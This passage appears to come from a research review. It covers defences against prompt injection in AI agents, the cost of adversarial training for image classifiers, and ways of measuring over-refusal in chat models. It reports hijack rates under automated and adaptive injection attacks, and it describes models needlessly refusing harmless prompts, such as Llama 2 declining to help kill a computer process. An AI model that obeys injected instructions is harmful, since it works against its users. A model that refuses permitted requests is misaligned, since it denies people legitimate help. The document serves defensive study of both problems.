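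He et al. used the same score to look for strategy collapse. They built dictionaries from each tool's growing collection and measured how well these explained ChatInject attacks, which none of the tools had used. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two dictionaries, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. On Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.35 and PIPETTE-Red's reached 0.77.

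These scores fit the explanation, but they depend on a language model's ratings, which He and colleagues have not checked against human judgements. The collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled their attacks, so low coverage may not be the only reason for the weaker defences.

### PIPETTE under fixed and adaptive attackers

The full PIPETTE system also changes how the defending agent trains. Before each action, the agent checks whether the text it has just read contains instructions and whether the action it plans serves the user's task. It gets one reward for making these checks and another for finishing the task without obeying the injection. A third reward favours individual words that the agent would be more likely to write if someone had told it to ignore the injection.

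Most of the gain against ChatInject came without these additions. On Qwen3-4B, training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks with only the task reward cut the hijack rate from 46.19% to 3.57%, and the full method cut it to 1.43%.

The average hijack rate across five fixed attacks on AgentDojo, with 420 cases each, fell from 33.29% to 0.48% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.48% to 0.43% on Llama-3.1-8B. These attacks were new to the agents, but the examples used to teach the checks included some of AgentDojo's weaker attacks, which He and colleagues left out of the test.

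The next table gives hijack rates (%) under the two adaptive attacks on the 40 difficult tasks. SecOPD is another defence trained on injections.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 |
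| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Its built-in training only | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 |

PIPETTE had the lowest rate in every comparison. The reductions on the two larger models are too large to attribute to the small number of tasks. However, a language model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the adaptive attacks, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger attack budget might succeed more often. They also ran the loop only once, so they did not look for weaknesses the training might have created.

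### Variety from many defenders

An attacker may also use more varied attacks if it has to beat many different defenders. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of its recent GPT-5 models. In early runs against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Adding defenders robust to different attacks encouraged it to look for each one's weakness. After an early version trained against nine fixed defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed against others.

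Training the attacker and defender together also helped. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three attackers: one that never changed, the same one with the ability to test its attacks on the defender, and one that kept learning. The defender trained against the attacker that kept learning was the most robust on held-out tests of injections placed directly in the chat.

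OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The developers held out from training the strongest half of a set of attacks, some whole datasets and every coding-agent task. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and up to 89% in one. It also resisted every injection in a human-written collection from a 2025 competition. When GPT-Red attacked it adaptively in scenarios from that competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.

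The human-written injections are the clearest test of transfer to another source of attacks, but they are fixed, not adapted to GPT-5.6. The adaptive test used the same attacker that supplied the training data. Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's earlier models, which differ from it in many other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from training on varied attacks.

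### Variety of strategy or ignorance of the type

In the PIPETTE comparison, none of the three attackers was given named attack types. After the same kind of reinforcement learning on the same Qwen3-4B model, the worst hijack rate ranged from 20.0% to 47.5%, depending on the attacker. The lack of named types cannot explain that range because it applied to all three attackers. Differences in strategy coverage could, although the attack collections also differed in size.

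According to Damianakis and Psounis, *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues' study of reusable jailbreak skills, found that robustness to unseen jailbreaks improved as the training data covered more skills, even with the amount of data held fixed. Since those skills came from existing jailbreaks, the result also suggests that known attacks can supply useful variety.

Training a defender on invented attacks that lack variety can make it more vulnerable to unseen ones. In an earlier study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the PIPETTE team added machine-generated injections to a defender's training, but most of these resembled one of two templates. Damianakis and Psounis report that the success rate of an unseen attack family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. When the team rewarded the attacker for new strategies and trained the agent to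 check its actions against the user's task, six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on another.

*SecAlign* (2024) trains a model to prefer answers to the user's real instruction over answers to an injected one, using only two simple attack types. In 90% of cases the injection states a new instruction, and in the rest it first imitates a completed reply. Damianakis and Psounis note that *SecAlign* nevertheless reported robustness to stronger attacks absent from its training. However, adaptive attackers later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign.

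Tests by He and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that narrow training can look safe when the attacks are fixed. Meta-SecAlign and PIPETTE had almost equal average hijack rates against fixed AgentDojo attacks, at 0.81% and 0.43%. Under the genetic search, the rates were 12.5% and 2.5%. The search results represent only five hijacked tasks and one, and the two defences also train differently, but gaps in coverage should matter most against a search that can try new strategies.

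Variety in the training attacks therefore explains transfer better than not knowing the attack type in advance does. CHASE's results fit either explanation, but the PIPETTE and skill-coverage results favour variety, as does the success of *MixAT*, which added a known jailbreak type to continuous adversarial training. An automated attacker is still useful because it can find strategies that no developer has listed, but it needs an incentive to keep searching for them.

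A more direct test would train one defender on invented attacks and another on several named families, with equal numbers of examples and equal coverage of strategies. If the defender trained on invented attacks still resisted withheld attacks better, leaving the types unnamed would itself be beneficial. Damianakis and Psounis propose a related experiment comparing defenders trained on their own attacks with defenders trained on other tools' attacks, using the same training budget. They have not yet run it.

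## The cost on ordinary inputs: accuracy, usefulness and over-refusal

Robust classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary images than classifiers trained without attacks. Generalisation now means performance on new ordinary inputs, except in the discussion of robust overfitting.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench with published figures for ordinary training, matching the architecture where possible. Accuracies below are averages in per cent, gaps are in percentage points, and attack limits are on the 0–255 scale.

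| Images and attack | Classifiers | Clean | Robust | Clean accuracy gap | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ up to 8 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 up to 127.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ up to 8 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ up to 4 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

For about half of the classifiers, Bunzel had to use the figure for a related architecture, and the last column excludes those classifiers. One ImageNet classifier scored 0.39 points above its ordinary counterpart, but the ImageNet comparisons use ordinary networks trained with older recipes, which probably makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

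The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet classifiers rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, the latest year covered, though newer architectures probably account for some of the gain.

### A case where the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Like Tramèr and Boneh's toy problem, their example has one strong feature and many weak ones, and an L∞ attacker can reverse only the weak ones. Here the strong feature matches the label with probability p, and a classifier that averages enough weak features can exceed 99% accuracy.

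The theorem states that if a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs is at most δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier's robust accuracy is at most 19 times its clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

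This happens because the attack makes most inputs look like a rare kind of ordinary input. In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak features point to the correct one. To reach 99% clean accuracy, a classifier can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases, since that alone produces a 1% error rate. After the attack, the features disagree in the same way in 95% of examples, but the strong feature is now correct. The classifier can't distinguish these cases from the ordinary ones, so it still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them and classifies them correctly in at most 19% of all attacked examples.

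More training data does not help, because the conflict is in the data itself. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a related result for a simple kind of transformer. Except in one special case, adversarial training leaves the model with a fixed amount of extra error on ordinary inputs, even with unlimited data.

### Limited data and imperfect training

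Researchers disagree about whether photographs are like this example. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images of different classes are. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes has an L∞ distance of about 54. The usual attack limit is 8, so an attacked training image is still at least about 46 from any training image of another class. They prove that when classes are separated like this, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust.

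Building that classifier requires knowing every possible image in each class, and the proof gives no way to learn it from a limited sample. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained were much more accurate on their training images than on new ones, with and without attacks. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap and improved clean and robust accuracy for two methods. The measurements also cover only L∞ distance, so they do not establish that the classes stay separate under warping or fog.

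Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that limited data can cause the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs even when a perfect model exists. Suppose the right answer is always three times feature A, and feature B is irrelevant. The training data contains neither feature, so a model that prefers small weights gives both a weight of zero. Developers then add one correct example in which A and B are both 1 and the answer is 3. The smallest weights that fit this example are 1.5 for each feature. If A has a variance of 1 and B a variance of 10, both around zero, adding this correct example raises the average squared error from 9 to about 24.8, because the model now relies on B as much as A. Enough further examples would correct the weights.

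Robust self-training reduces the loss of clean accuracy. It uses an ordinary classifier to label extra images, then trains a robust one on all the images. With 500,000 extra CIFAR-10-like images, the robust classifier's clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its accuracy under L∞ attacks rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary classifier scored 95.2% on clean images, or 96.4% when it also had the extra images. Comparing the self-trained classifier with the 96.4% figure is fairer because both used the extra images. On that basis, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust classifiers fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

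The two sides also report different effects of data size. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training images were scarce but reduced it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Both findings could be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which, for a weak attacker, the loss first grows with more data and then shrinks.

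Raghunathan and colleagues also point out that people easily recognise slightly altered images, so a robust and accurate classifier must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that machines beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. In that case, a model that gave up those features would lose accuracy even if a perfect classifier existed.

Recent experiments suggest that part of the accuracy loss is avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked at CIFAR-10 training images that a classifier labels correctly but that an attacker can fool with a tenth of the usual limit. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly changed final robustness, and a suitably weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images instead reduced robustness substantially. Full-strength attacks on the most fragile images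 therefore seem to lower accuracy while adding little robustness.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes a proposal that the classifiers are too simple to be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt this explanation because deep networks can fit even random labels. For photographs with the usual limits on pixel changes, the evidence suggests that limited data and imperfect training are major causes, but remedies so far have reduced the trade-off without removing it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls the trade-off hard to handle.

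### Setting the balance with TRADES

Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. The best-known method is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from the fact that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it already gets the clean image wrong, or it gets the clean image right but the attack pushes the image across a decision boundary:

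$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

For a classifier with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, the robust error of 54.2% consists of 12.7% clean error and 41.5% boundary error. TRADES has a separate term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x),y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

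The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attack can move the predicted probabilities, and β sets its weight. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The first term is then 0.11, and the second is 0.23 before weighting. With β at 6, the second term rises to 1.36, so training concentrates on making the two predictions agree.

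This table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 under L∞ attacks of up to about 8:

| β | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses about four points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds one point and loses two. On handwritten digits, Zhang, Xing and colleagues found that clean accuracy barely changed. TRADES remains a common baseline, and *SORA* (2026) uses it with β set to 6.

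Changing how often clean images appear in training is another way to set the balance. When Hou and Liu doubled the weight on clean images, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 92.1% to 92.8% on clean images and from 43.5% to 44.9% under L∞ attacks of up to 8. A larger network gained 0.4 points of clean accuracy but lost 1.6 under attack.

### Robust overfitting

Longer training can also make a classifier less robust to the training attack on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD and tested it throughout. Its error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. Ordinary training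 rarely has this problem, and developers often run it for as long as they can.

The effect appeared on four image datasets, with both L∞ and L2 attacks. On ImageNet, the error rate under L∞ attacks rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Data augmentation and penalties on large weights did no better than stopping training early, although extra unlabelled images sometimes helped.

Robust overfitting makes it easy to misjudge a new method. PGD training stopped at its best point reached an error rate of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, which had seemed a large improvement on PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rate rose to 50.6%. The 43.2% and 43.4% figures are slightly optimistic because both come from versions chosen using the test images.

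The best point to stop training may also depend on whether developers score withheld attacks by the average or the worst case, since longer training moved these two scores in opposite directions in *MultiRobustBench*.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

For a chat model, the closest equivalent of a clean error is often an unnecessary refusal. XSTest pairs safe prompts, such as a question about killing a computer process, with similar unsafe ones. Llama 2 refused to answer that question, and its response counted the process among the living beings it would not help harm. OR-Bench's harmless prompts include a request for help with a website for debatable content. On both benchmarks, the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

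Attack success rate does not measure over-refusal, so a model that refused every prompt would have a perfect score of zero. Two models that each refuse 98 of 100 jailbreaks both have an attack success rate of 2%, even if one refuses 5 of 100 harmless prompts and the other refuses 60.

Defences can make a model refuse harmless prompts because its activations for harmless and harmful prompts may be similar. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to separate harmful from ordinary prompts. These classifiers tended to label OR-Bench's harmless prompts as harmful. Training a model to refuse harmful prompts is therefore likely to affect how it responds to harmless prompts like these.

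Over-refusal rates also depend on which prompts are used. In tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B refused 65.2% of prompts in a hard subset of OR-Bench. In the audit described next, it refused 11.1% of harmless OR-Bench prompts and 4.2% of safe XSTest prompts.

### The audit of 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight language models on XSTest, OR-Bench and two collections of text about demographic groups. They compared over-refusal with harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that produced an unsafe reply. The correlation was −0.032 (p = 0.89), so a model's over-refusal rate said almost nothing about how often it complied with harmful prompts. These are some of the OR-Bench results, in per cent:

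| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3 | 29.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7 | 11.7 |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so refusing more often is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The near-zero correlation is less certain. Without Airavata, the published OR-Bench rates have a correlation of about −0.38, though with so few models that could still be chance. Measurement error may also hide a relationship, since the correlation between the rates from the audit's two judge models was 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance.

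Even a reliable finding of zero correlation across the 21 models would not show what a particular training method does, because the models differ in their original training, safety data and developers. A well-trained model can do better than a poorly trained one on both measures, although a given defence would make either of them refuse more harmless prompts. The audit also used fixed benchmark prompts rather than jailbreaks adapted to each model.

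Comparing defences on the same starting model gives a different picture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did this with three models. Their averages for Llama-3-8B, in per cent, include these:

| Defence | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 40.3 |
| Circuit Breakers | 7.5 | 45.2 |
| DPO (preference training) | 5.2 | 55.9 |
| NPO (training away from harmful replies) | 2.6 | 89.8 |
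| Their own method | 8.6 | 25.4 |

Defences that stopped more attacks generally led to more refusals of harmless prompts. Across the original model and its eight defended versions, the correlation between attack success and over-refusal is about −0.77. It is −0.70 for Mistral-7B and −0.97 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The last row shows that this is avoidable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave less weight to harmful training examples that resembled prompts known to cause over-refusal, and trained the model to refuse even after a harmful reply had begun. They used 1,000 OR-Bench prompts in training, which could explain the improvement on that benchmark. But over-refusal also fell from 44.4% to 24.8% on FalseReject, a separate benchmark. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method barely changed either measure.

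### Separating breadth, strength and withholding

A method that trains without the test attacks often also covers more kinds of change (breadth) or larger changes (strength) than its rivals. Either can lower clean accuracy, whether or not developers withhold any attacks.

The best-documented loss of accuracy comes from training against stronger attacks. When Kang and colleagues raised the L∞ training limit from 8 to 32, clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by nine points. The smaller gap for L2 attacks in VanillaBench is consistent with this, since Bunzel considers the L2 limit a weaker threat than the L∞ one.

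The effect of training against more attack types on ordinary accuracy depends on which attacks a developer adds. In Raghunathan and colleagues' tests, training on rotations and shifts raised accuracy under that attack from 0.2% to 73.9%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. In Croce and Hein's experiments, extending an L∞ classifier to all three pixel distances lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by at most 1.5 points.

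Withholding an attack type from training does not by itself reduce clean accuracy, because a classifier trained on pixel changes has the same clean accuracy whether or not it is later tested with fog. Withholding fog is a disadvantage only if a classifier trained without it loses more clean accuracy in reaching a given robustness to fog than one trained with it. To measure the difference, developers would need two equally broad and strong mixtures of training attacks, one that includes fog and one that replaces it with another attack. They would then adjust both classifiers to the same accuracy under fog and compare their clean accuracy.

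Most of the losses reported for attack-agnostic methods combine the effect of withholding attacks with the effects of other changes. Variation regularisation lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by between 3 and 10 points, and one version of PAT lowered clean accuracy by about 15, but both methods also changed how strongly the classifier had to resist altered images. The lower MT-Bench scores after CHASE and personality training likewise reflect both a new training method and the withholding of attacks.

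On CIFAR-10, self-bounded PAT and PAT with the variation penalty both at least matched the union accuracy of training on all four test attacks. Compared with that training, clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower for self-bounded PAT and 1.1 points higher for PAT with the variation penalty. Breadth and strength were not equal in either comparison, but these results don't indicate that withholding attacks from training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount.

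The closest test for language models is the AttentionSwitch comparison. Withholding jailbreaks from training, by replacing the mixed examples with plain requests, hardly changed robustness, over-refusal or the share of ordinary requests answered. However, a model without earlier refusal training might have to refuse much more widely to reach the same robustness.
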